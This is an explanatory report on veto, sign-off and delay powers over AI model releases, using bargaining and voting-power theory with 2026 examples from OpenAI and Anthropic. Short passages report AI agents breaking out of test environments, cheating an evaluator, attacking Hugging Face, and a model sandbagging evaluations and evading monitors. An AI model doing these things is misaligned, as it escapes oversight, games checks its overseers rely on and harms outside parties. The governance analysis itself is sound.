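# Veto and sign-off rights over AI releases: what they are worth and when they are used

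## What is a veto over an AI release, and who holds one?

A veto over an AI release is the power to stop a company from making an AI model available to people outside the company, even if everyone else wants the release. Few people or bodies have that power outright. More can only withhold a signature, delay a release for some weeks, attach conditions or give advice. The holders of these powers include safety staff and directors inside AI companies, and business partners, evaluators and governments outside them. The companies set out their own approach in safety frameworks, which are published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards before a model goes into use.

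On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. Two days earlier, it had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of its safety framework, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. Given the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's staff tested the model. An outside firm, Gray Swan, helped test its resistance to malicious instructions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its in-house preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

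The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, reviews test results in detail. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend release, more tests, or stronger safeguards first, but it cannot stop a release. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group. The board can reverse him, and its Safety and Security Committee has had the authority to delay a release since OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The directors get their briefings from the company's leadership.

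Those rules date from April 2025. Two weeks before the Astra announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting them, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the 2025 text, the leadership also makes the final decision on changes to the rules, subject to the board.

### One invented release under different rules

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. On 25 May its head of safety learns that the model will write working attacks on hospital software. Her engineers need until 15 July to fix this. The chief executive expects a rival to launch that same week and wants to keep the 1 June date.

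If she has a right of *advisory review*, the company only has to hear her before the release. The chief executive reads her memo and releases on 1 June. A *power to delay* of up to thirty days moves the release to 1 July. That is still two weeks before the fix is ready, so the hospitals gain only if the chief executive would rather wait two more weeks than release with her warning on file.

A *veto right* lets her stop the release by herself, while a *sign-off right* means the release may not go ahead until she approves it. In this case, either right leads to the same outcome, and the model comes out on 15 July with the fix. But if the test results arrived on 3 June instead of 25 May, a veto holder would have no ground to act on 1 June, and the model would go out. Under a sign-off rule, it would be held until she approved it. The sign-off rule therefore gives the developer a reason to finish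 the tests early, which a veto alone does not.

An *override* is a rule or practice that lets someone else release the system despite the veto holder's refusal. If a majority of the board can overrule her, the release date depends on a few directors, who have her memo to consider. A chief executive who can dismiss her and appoint a more willing successor the same day also has an override, whether or not the rules mention it.

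A *recall* is an order to withdraw a model after its release. If hospitals report attacks on 20 June, a recall can quickly end access through the developer's own servers, but it does not undo three weeks of attacks. If the developer has let anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), the recall also does not affect the downloaded copies.

Anyone with one of the stronger powers can also use it to negotiate a compromise. For example, she might approve a release on 1 June to a hundred vetted customers but make everyone else wait until July.

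### The stages before a general release

Astra reached the public in stages, and a veto could have applied at each one. During training, OpenAI paused some of its work for two weeks after AI agents under test broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also held back one large training run until 28 August. The next stage was internal deployment (a company's use of its own model in its work). For this stage, OpenAI introduced an initial period of restricted use and "blocking" tests, which a model must pass before internal use. These tests check whether the model stays within the limits its makers set.

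Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI then released the model to chosen customers, first to organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, with paying ChatGPT users and developers due to get it "in the coming days". Even then, OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. After general release, the only stage left is recall.

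A veto over general release alone would not have prevented the July incident, because everything in it happened before such a veto applies. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and evaluation runs got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

A company can also profit from a model that it never sells. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, mainly for AI research, and some never to be used anywhere else. Such a company loses less from a refusal to release. The dangers that most worry Stix and colleagues, such as a model covertly working against its developer while helping to automate the developer's research, can arise without any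 release.

OpenAI's next model partly illustrates this. The company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in tests of its conduct, but said it would keep building later versions from the same base model (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

A release is also harder to refuse late in the process. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as the last of possibly hundreds of decisions, and say it can be made inevitable by earlier ones, such as which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

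OpenAI has since moved some of its checks to earlier stages of development. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, though it called a full safety case, of the kind the nuclear industry uses, an aspiration. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review for each move from research to internal use and from internal use to release, but the company says only that it "may" review its determinations with the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers internal use only "in some cases".

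Whether a law grants power over "deployment" or "release" could matter a good deal. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than a public or commercial release. A power over deployment may therefore cover a model in internal use even when a power over release does not.

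### Formal and real authority

A veto is worth little to someone who cannot tell when to use it. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and tends to go to whoever has the information.

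In the model, a principal has the right to choose among projects, an agent can propose one, and each can spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and then makes her own choice. Otherwise she accepts what an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice could be ruinous and their interests overlap enough to make his proposal better than choosing no project. If the principal is a board committee and the agent is the developer, a committee that can establish the facts for itself in two releases out of ten controls only those two decisions, although it has the right to make all ten.

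The fit with AI releases is imperfect, because a committee that knows nothing about a model can refuse to sign. It will sign if it believes that most models it cannot examine are harmless. If it believes that releasing an unexamined model is worse than releasing none, it will refuse until the developer brings evidence, and its ignorance will then delay the developer.

In the model, a watchful principal also has a drawback, because an agent who expects her to overrule him puts less effort into finding things out. A developer may likewise be reluctant to run tests whose results could only count against it.

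Rosenbacke and colleagues name four things that people need to stop a system in practice: information, authority, independence and time. A veto clause provides the authority. Information is harder to secure, because even the developer's own can be inadequate, and a committee that relies on the company's test report will miss whatever the tests missed. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade oversight, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions.

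People can also have real authority over releases without a formal right to block them. Safety advisers, for example, have a good deal of control if the chief executive has never gone against their advice and would find it awkward to start.

### Kinds of holder

Even full access to an AI company would not give outside evaluators a veto over its releases, since in Rosenbacke and colleagues' account they can look and warn but cannot stop a release. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with nearly the same access as a company's employees. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase of such work with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays the terms for Apollo, which sends a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential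 information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

| Kind of holder | Present example | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advisory review |
| Board committee | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Delay |
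| Outside trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Indirect, through the choice of directors |
| Business partner | Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service | Refusal to carry a model in its own channel |
| Evaluator | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Reports and warnings |
| Regulator | European Commission, under the EU AI Act | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
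| National-security agency | The US government, in its 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Order to stop |

Roughly speaking, those nearest to the model know the most about it and can force the least.

### The dispute over such rights

Some people see these powers as the main check on a race to release. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe companies that each move faster than any of them thinks wise because none can slow the others. They want every company to have someone who can stop a system, not just recommend stopping it. But one company's veto restrains only that company, and a rival's conduct can weaken it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise,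 and stay more protective than the competitor.

Others think these rights have little real effect. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra just before its developer conference, while users were promising to switch to Anthropic. He still thinks it naive to leave the decision to any private company, because trailing firms have huge incentives to dismiss safety concerns, and he wants governments to decide which models are safe to release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but did not identify the body that made the decision. So although the episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back its own model, it does little to show that anyone's veto was the reason.

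Rosenbacke and colleagues treat stop powers that nobody has used or tested as claims rather than facts. They seem right to demand proof, but an unused veto may still influence a release, because a developer may fix or drop in advance whatever it expects the holder to refuse.

The remaining objection is that veto holders can be wrong or have aims other than safety. Caution already has a downside in the Astra case, where OpenAI expects its safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. A business partner could give its consent in exchange for better terms. A government that can block a model as unsafe can also block one to punish a critic or favour a competitor, which is a serious problem for Jackson's proposal. A weakness of company vetoes is that a chief executive who dislikes his safety committee's refusal can replace the committee.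 A company can challenge a government's refusal in court, though the court may not act in time, or offer the government something in exchange for approval.

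## How does a power to refuse become bargaining power?

Someone who can stop a release can often get something in return for letting it go ahead. If the chief executive would rather add a safeguard than lose the launch, the holder of the veto or sign-off right can insist on the safeguard. Economists and political scientists have long studied how much the holder can get, usually in the context of local budgets and presidential vetoes.

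### A single take-it-or-leave-it offer

The standard model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which studies towns where residents vote on public spending. Officials propose a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level that the law sets in advance, such as zero or last year's budget. The officials in the model want to spend as much as possible, so they propose the largest budget that a majority prefers to the fallback.

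Suppose the typical voter wants to spend $5 million on schools and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If a rejection means no money for schools, she will accept anything up to $10 million, and the officials propose $10 million. If a rejection leaves $4 million in place, she will accept no more than $6 million. The officials therefore gain most when the fallback is worst for the voters. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters can be better off if officials may raise some taxes without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse.

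In an AI company, the chief executive makes the proposal and the holder takes the voters' place. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 100. The chief executive wants 20, because safeguards cost money and annoy customers, and the safety team wants 80. The team finds no release exactly as bad as a release *d* points away from its ideal, so *d* works as its blocking threshold. The outcome then follows in three steps:

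1. The team refuses anything below 80 − *d*.
2. The executive knows this and wants to stay as close to 20 as he can.
3. He offers the larger of 20 and 80 − *d*, and the team signs.

He offers 70 if *d* is 10 and 30 if *d* is 50. If *d* is 60 or more, he offers the 20 he wanted, so the veto is worth nothing.

The executive has a limit too. If he would rather drop the release than go above 60, and *d* is 10, no level suits both sides. The team then blocks the release, even though nobody has made a mistake.

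The executive chose 70 so that signing would leave the team no better off than having no release. Without the veto, he would have picked 20, so the team's gain from the veto is the difference between 20 and 70. He gets the rest of the agreement's value because only he makes offers.

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) adds an override to the model, in this case Congress's power to pass a law over the president's veto. The proposer then has to satisfy either the veto holder or the people who can overrule the holder, and he chooses whichever demands less. If the safety team demands 70 but the board would overrule it for any release at 30 or above, the executive offers 30. A second veto has the opposite effect, because the proposer must satisfy both holders and so has to meet the stricter demand.

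### The disagreement point

Each side's disagreement point is what it has if they reach no agreement. In the example, *d* measures how bad that point is for the safety team, and it can change even if the team's opinion of the model doesn't. Suppose a rival is about to launch a similar model with few safeguards. A refusal would then protect people less, and *d* might rise from 10 to 50, which would cut the safeguards from 70 to 30. The executive therefore has a reason to exaggerate how close the rival is to launching.

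A fallback acceptable to the team has the opposite effect. If a refusal means a hundred vetted customers get the model while engineers finish the safeguards, the team has less to fear from refusing. But so does the executive, who may no longer be willing to go as high as 60.

In Romer and Rosenthal's towns, the law fixes the fallback, so officials cannot change it. A chief executive can make the fallback worse by announcing a release date or signing contracts with customers before the veto holder decides, so that a refusal would also hurt the holder's colleagues. But a refusal would then hurt the executive more too, which could give the holder more bargaining power if the holder does not mind the pressure.

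A disagreement point is different from an *outside option*, which is something a person could leave the talks for. A head of safety, for example, could resign and take a job elsewhere. Suppose she and the company are dividing gains worth 100, she gets nothing while the talks go on, and leaving is worth 30 to her. One common method treats the 30 as her disagreement point, so she gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65 in all. But if she would get 50 without the option, nobody will believe that she would give up 50 for 30, so the option should not change the deal. The company would have to match the option only if leaving were worth more than 50 to her. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested both predictions in *An outside option experiment*, and the one based on credible exits did well. On this account, a head of safety gains nothing by threatening to resign unless leaving would be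 better for her than the deal she would get otherwise.

### Counter-offers and patience

Many holders can name the terms on which they would sign, as well as say yes or no. Ariel Rubinstein modelled such bargaining in 1982, with two sides who take turns proposing how to divide a gain until one accepts the other's proposal. Each side has a patience value δ (delta) between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of a deal's value that remains for that side if the same deal comes one round later. A side with a δ of 0.9 loses a tenth of the remaining value with each round of delay.

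Call the side that proposes first side 1. Let *x* be the share that side 1 keeps when it proposes, and *y* the share that side 2 keeps when it proposes. Side 1 has to leave side 2 just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = δ₁*x*. Solving the two equations gives the first proposer's share:

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If a firm with a δ of 0.9 makes the first proposal to a holder with a δ of 0.99, the firm keeps 0.01/0.109, or about 9%. If the values are swapped, it keeps about 92%. A difference in patience that looks small therefore largely determines the split. Yildiz shows in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration* that when both sides are equally patient, the first proposer's share is 1/(1 + δ). That is about 53% at a δ of 0.9, and it approaches half as patience grows.

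John Nash's older bargaining solution also gives half as the answer here. It picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) describes two versions of bargaining, one where the reason to settle is impatience and one where it is the risk that the talks collapse. In both versions, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the impatience or risk becomes very small.

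The safeguards example shows how much the team can gain from making counter-offers. Suppose *d* is 50 and the executive will accept no level above 60, so both sides prefer any level between 30 and 60 to no release. If only the executive can propose, the agreed level is 30. If they take turns proposing, and the executive has a δ of 0.9 against the team's 0.99, it is about 57. If those δ values are swapped, so that the executive is the more patient side, it is about 32.

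A firm with a launch date and a rival close behind is probably more impatient than its safety team, whose salary doesn't depend on the release date. However, patience helps the team only if it can make offers. Cameron and McCarty report a result by the political scientist David Primo (2002) for cases where the same side makes every proposal and knows what the veto holder will accept. The proposer then makes the same offer in every round, for almost any degree of patience on either side. The veto holder gains nothing by waiting, because the next offer will be no better. A right to attach conditions to an approval may therefore be worth much more than a right only to refuse, even if both rights can stop the same releases.

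### When the proposer does not know the holder's resolve

A proposer with full information never makes an offer he expects the veto holder to refuse. Many real vetoes seem to come from misjudgement. In Cameron and McCarty's simplest model of such misjudgement, the proposer does not know which of two kinds of holder he faces.

Suppose the executive would concede up to 90 points to save a valuable release. A lenient team signs at 30, and a strict one only at 70. If he offers 70, either team signs and he gains 20 points compared with no release. If he offers 30, he gains 60 points with a lenient team, but a strict one refuses. The lower offer is better on average if he thinks the chance of a strict team is below two-thirds. Vetoes become more likely as the two sides' wishes move further apart, because the proposer must then concede more to be sure of a signature.

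A lenient team would like the executive to think it is strict, so it can threaten to refuse. In a 1989 model by Steven Matthews, which Cameron and McCarty review, veto holders can make threats without penalty, so the proposer learns only a limited amount from them. A veto holder who is content with the proposer's favourite terms may say so, while all the others make the same threat. Some of those who threaten are bluffing, but the proposer still concedes more after a threat than after a friendly message.

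The team can also refuse an offer it would like. Suppose the executive would take a refusal as proof that the team is strict and come back with 70, but there is a one-in-four chance that the launch collapses before he does. A lenient team values a three-in-four chance of 70 more than a certain 59, so he has to offer about 60 to get its signature at once, twice what he would offer if he had only one chance.

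A reputation for refusing is most useful when many decisions lie ahead. In a 1997 model by McCarty, a president and Congress bargain over one bill after another. Congress makes larger concessions early in the president's term, because a president with years left has more reason to veto a tolerable bill to get better ones later. By the same logic, a head of safety who refuses the first of five planned releases may get better terms on the other four, while one who retires next month gains nothing beyond the current release. The reputation also belongs to her personally, so the company can get rid of it by replacing her.

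She can also appear too demanding. If the executive won't go above 60 and believes she would reject anything below 70, he has no reason to offer a compromise.

### Commitment

Suppose the executive knows that *d* is 50. The team can announce that it will sign nothing below 60, but the announcement does not bind it. If he offers 35 and sticks to it, the team would still rather sign than have no release, so he can hold out until it signs. A rule that forbids the team to sign below 60 would force him to offer 60, as long as he cannot change the rule. OpenAI's leaders can change such a rule unless the board stops them.

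The executive may have the same weakness. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) studies a proposer who can make offers indefinitely, does not know what the veto holder wants, and cannot promise to stop conceding. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own), the proposer starts with a demanding offer and compromises fast, because after each refusal he would rather improve the offer than wait. A patient holder who foresees this gets close to its favourite terms, unless those are extreme.

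Ali and colleagues' main result is that another equilibrium can exist, in which the proposer does about as well as if he could bind himself in advance. He does this by making a very modest offer first, a strategy they call leapfrogging.

Suppose an executive and a veto holder are bargaining over what share of customers will get a model. The executive wants 100% and doesn't know whether the holder is cautious or relaxed. A cautious holder would like 40% and accepts anything up to 80%. A relaxed holder would like 70% and accepts even 100%, but prefers 80%. If the executive asks for 100% and is ready to come down to 80%, a relaxed holder waits for the 80%. The executive can instead open with slightly less than 40%. A cautious holder accepts, since this is almost what it wants. A relaxed holder refuses, since it finds the offer no better than 100% a round later. The executive learns from the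 refusal that the holder is relaxed, and can insist on 100% from then on. He does better this way than by offering 80% to everyone if he thinks the chance of a relaxed holder is above two-thirds.

A holder who turns down a cautious release can therefore end up with a much bolder one. The theory does not predict which of these outcomes will occur. Ali and colleagues attribute the outcome to norms, meaning what the two sides have come to expect of each other. Release approvals at AI companies are probably too new to have such norms.

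### Why few vetoes prove little

In the basic model the safety team moves the safeguards from 20 to 70 without refusing anything. An outsider counting vetoes would find none, the same count as at a company where the team has never dared to refuse. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the frequency of vetoes does not show how strong veto power is. Power indices, which rate voters by how often their votes decide a result, do not help either, because they do not account for what people want.

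US presidents may have held back from using the veto for different reasons at different times. Over the three decades to 2016, presidents routinely sent Congress formal threats to veto pending bills while actual vetoes became much rarer, according to *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*. McCarty (2002) notes that many historians and political scientists date the veto's modern role in bargaining to a relatively late period. Some of them think that a norm of deference to Congress kept early presidents from using the veto except to defend the Constitution.

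Cameron and McCarty suggest looking at how often bills the president opposes pass, which should be rare if his veto is effective. The equivalent for AI would be to count the releases that went ahead against the veto holder's wishes, and to compare each release with the company's first plan for it. Both require internal records.

Frequent vetoes don't prove that the veto holder is strong, because a proposer may want a refusal. In what Tim Groseclose and Nolan McCarty call the blame game, Congress sends the president a bill he is sure to veto, to make him look extreme to voters. A chief executive who wanted to be rid of a safety committee could similarly submit a release that the committee has to refuse, then complain to the board that the committee blocks everything. This works only if the board is unsure of the committee's views, because otherwise it would learn nothing from the refusal.

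Most of the evidence on how well these models predict real behaviour is about US presidents. In *Veto Bargaining*, Cameron analyses how presidents used threats and vetoes to win concessions when the other party controlled Congress. Cameron and McCarty say that data on threats from Truman to Clinton strongly support Matthews's model, although Cameron is partly judging his own work there. Another paper used the rate of veto overrides to test two models of vetoes and found both inadequate. Cameron replies to it in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions* (2012).

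Holders may not always sign when a deal leaves them slightly better off. In the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment, one person offers to share some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. People often turn down low offers that would have left them richer, and proposers tend to offer more than the theory predicts. A safety team offered terms that only just meet its minimum might likewise refuse out of anger. Cameron and McCarty caution that the ultimatum game differs from veto bargaining in several ways, and in 2004 they knew of hardly any experiments on veto bargaining itself.

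### A right to refuse or a right to compensation

The law could protect people whom a release might harm by giving them a veto, or by letting the release go ahead and making the developer pay for the damage. The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, drew this distinction for rights in general. *Who Owns What?* illustrates it with a polluter and a resident. If the law gives the resident a right to live without the pollution, a *property rule* lets her forbid it until the polluter pays the price she asks. Under a *liability rule*, the polluter may carry on but must pay damages set by a court. Calabresi and Melamed's third category, *inalienability*, covers rights that the owner may not sell.

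TOTM's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a blog post on the article of the same name, explains that property rules, which give a right to refuse, work best where the harm is hard to value in advance and bargaining is easy. Liability rules, which give a right to compensation, work best where the value is clearer and bargaining is difficult. AI releases don't fit either rule neatly. Nobody can say in advance how much harm attacks on hospitals would do, which favours a right to refuse, but a developer cannot negotiate with every hospital, which favours compensation. Bargaining is easier if a single holder of the right to refuse acts for everyone at risk, provided the holder wants what they would want.

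Compensation is also too weak a deterrent against the worst risks, because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

The main economic objection to a right to refuse is *hold-up*, in which one side spends money it cannot get back and the other side then uses its power to refuse to claim part of the proceeds. Suppose a developer needs a business partner's consent to release a model that costs $500 million to train and will bring in $800 million. If they bargain before training and split the $300 million gain evenly, each gets $150 million. If they bargain after training, the $500 million is already spent and the full $800 million is at stake. An even split then gives each side $400 million, so the developer loses $100 million overall. A developer that foresees this may not train the model, even though both sides could have profited.

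A liability rule prevents this, since the partner no longer sets the price, and so does agreeing on terms before the training run. A safety team can benefit from negotiating late. Once the training money is gone, the executive will accept stricter safeguards, because even a reduced income from the model is better than none. But the team, or whoever else holds the right, could also use this leverage to demand things that have nothing to do with the model's risks.

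### How well the models fit AI releases

Safety staff usually cannot take payment for a signature, because a check that the company could buy off would not constrain it. Their right is close to inalienable. Rubinstein's model, in which two sides divide a sum between them, fits business partners better, and perhaps governments. Safety staff gain mainly through the terms of the release, so the scale from 20 to 80 describes their position better. Still, a company can reward a cooperative team with promotions or computing power for its research, and it can withhold both. Such rewards give the team more to lose by refusing, which raises *d*.

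A larger problem with the comparison to presidential vetoes is that a different side lacks information. A president can read the bill, but Congress has to guess what he will accept. In an AI company, the executive may know quite well what the safety team will accept, while the team depends on the developer for facts about the model. Suppose the team wants a safeguard score of at least 70 but suspects that the developer's reports overstate the score by up to 20 points. It will refuse anything below a reported 90. An honest developer willing to go as high as 80 then can't release its model, even though both sides would have accepted a true score of 70. Developers with good safeguards should therefore want outside evaluators whom the team trusts.

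The bargaining models also leave out internal use of an AI system after a refusal, since they treat a refusal as the end of the matter or at least a return to the status quo. A company that can still use the system internally loses less from a refusal, so the executive will concede less to avoid one. If internal use lowers the most he will concede from 60 to 40, a team that would have signed at 50 now has to block the release.

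Finally, the same people bargain over one release after another. In *Repeated bargaining*, a game-theory paper, a dispute over one deal stops all later deals until the two sides resolve it, and the opportunities that arrive in the meantime are lost. With so much to lose, the two sides agree every time in the paper's main equilibrium. An AI company loses less when a release is refused. OpenAI, for example, could keep building on the base model behind the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A refusal that blocks only one version gives the holder less power than the paper's model would suggest, unless the next version has the same fault and the holder is still there to refuse it.

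## How can the value of a veto be measured?

There are at least four ways to value a veto. One can work out how often the holder's vote decides the result, estimate what a delay would cost the developer, look at what people pay for consent in other fields, or compare outcomes with and without the right. These methods can give very different answers, and only the last can show whether a release became safer.

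### Power indices

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the best-known power index in 1954. Imagine the members of a voting body joining the "yes" side one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, exactly one member turns a losing side into a winning one, and that member is *pivotal*. A member's score is:

orders in which the member is pivotal / all possible orders

Suppose a release needs the approval of a safety reviewer and any two of three executives. The four people can join in 24 orders. The reviewer is pivotal when she joins third or fourth, because at least two executives have joined before her. That happens in 12 of the orders, so she scores 1/2. Each executive scores 1/6.

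An override can reduce her score a lot. If the three executives can release the model without her when they all agree, any three of the four people can approve a release, and everyone scores 1/4. If any two executives can release it without her, she never decides anything and scores 0, even if the rules still require the company to ask for her signature.

John Banzhaf's index counts groups of people instead of orders. In the version without an override, four groups can approve the release: the reviewer with each of the three pairs of executives, and all four people together. By leaving, the reviewer could stop any of the four groups from approving the release, and each executive could stop two. That makes ten cases, so the reviewer scores 4/10 and each executive 2/10.

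Both indices mix the power to stop a decision with the power to help one pass. In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman proposed a measure that suits a veto better, the share of approving groups that a member could block by leaving. The reviewer scores 1 on this measure, or 3/5 if the three executives can jointly override her.

The classic case is the UN Security Council. It has fifteen members, and a resolution needs nine votes in favor and none against from the five permanent members. On the Shapley–Shubik index, each permanent member scores 19.6% and each of the ten temporary members 0.19%, which makes a permanent seat about 105 times as powerful. On the Banzhaf index, the scores are 16.7% and 1.7%, a ratio of about 10. The indices differ because they rest on different assumptions, neither of which describes how diplomats vote. Shapley–Shubik treats every order in which members could join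 a coalition as equally likely, while Banzhaf treats every possible coalition as equally likely.

An index can still show what a list of votes hides. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. According to its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Where a simple majority decides, that company scores 1 and all other shareholders score 0, despite having 49.9% of the votes. The founders do not control everything this way, because an outside trust generally elects a majority of the directors.

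The main fault of power indices is that they depend only on the voting rules. A reviewer who owes her job to the chief executive and signs whatever he sends her scores 1/2, the same as one who has refused twice this year. The indices also do not account for a thirty-day delay or conditions attached to an approval. They are most useful for showing where a decision can be overridden. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scores 0 under the company's 2025 rules because the chief executive may decide without it. Any influence it has must come from its knowledge or its standing with him.

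### The cost of delay

A developer will not give up more to avoid a delay than the delay would cost. This puts a ceiling on what the holder of a power to delay can obtain:

ceiling = monthly sales × months of delay × share of delayed sales lost for good + losses to rivals

If a model would earn $1 billion a month and 30% of delayed sales never come back, a one-month delay costs $300 million, before any losses to rivals. Receiving the other $700 million a month late costs only about $6 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. The chief executive should therefore accept a safeguard the reviewer wants if it would cost the developer $200 million, but wait out the month if it would cost $400 million.

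If the holder can refuse permanently, the most it could get is much higher. That maximum is the whole value of the release, minus what the developer could still earn by using the model internally or selling the next one. In either case, the holder may get much less than the maximum, depending on who makes the offers and who loses less by waiting.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the sums involved. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue, according to the prospectus as reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If that share applies to the third quarter, new models earned at least $4.5 billion a month.

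Delaying one model by a month would cost far less than $4.5 billion, because that sum came from several models and many customers would have kept paying for an older Claude while they waited. If a delay lost a tenth of the sum, the ceiling would be about $450 million a month, but the tenth is only a guess.

A large share of the sales missed during a delay may be lost for good. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A firm that would have used a new model to write software in June probably won't use it twice as much in July to catch up. The share also depends on when the next model comes out. If a model would sell well for six months before its successor replaces it, a month's delay removes a sixth of that time, unless the successor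 is delayed by a month too.

Strictly speaking, the formula should use profit, since a developer that sells less also needs less computing power. But Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion in total, largely regardless of how much capacity it uses. Because so many of its costs are fixed, most of the revenue from a lost sale is lost profit, unless the company can use the idle computers for other work.

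Losses to rivals are the hardest part to estimate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he called this substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in six weeks and might lose few customers, while one with a one-month lead would fall behind. Losses can therefore rise suddenly when a rival's model becomes the better one.

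Some evidence suggests that falling behind is expensive. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 145% to 45% in the third quarter, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this largely to its models being weaker than OpenAI's. That is a commentator's reading, and growth of 145% a quarter was unlikely to last anyway.

A company loses less to rivals when a regulator delays every developer equally than when its own safety team delays it alone, so developers have a reason to prefer a common rule. Thezvi reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The company's later six-week delay suggests that it will accept at least some of the losses from slowing down alone.

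In its prospectus, Anthropic treats new models as essential to revenue growth and acknowledges that stronger safeguards can delay them. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. These warnings are weak evidence of how large the cost is, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages.

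Stock prices might give another estimate. If investors thought a delay would cost a company $5 billion, its market value should fall by about that much when they learn of it, apart from the effect of other news. But Anthropic's shares were up 8% around the time of Amodei's announcement, according to the Financial Times figure in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). This doesn't show that delay is profitable, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and a single day's price also reflects everything else that investors learned or hoped for that day.

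The main fault of the delay-cost measure is that the developer supplies most of the numbers. The developer knows its sales forecasts better than the veto holder does, and it may exaggerate the cost of delay to make a refusal look unreasonable or understate it to make a threat look weak. The ceiling also doesn't depend on whether the holder is willing to use the veto, and a committee that never dares to refuse gets nothing from it, even if it is $300 million.

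### What people pay for consent

In some fields, people can buy votes or consent, and the price gives a more direct measure. Some companies issue two kinds of shares with similar rights to dividends, of which only one kind can vote. The voting premium is:

(price of a voting share − price of a non-voting share) / price of a non-voting share

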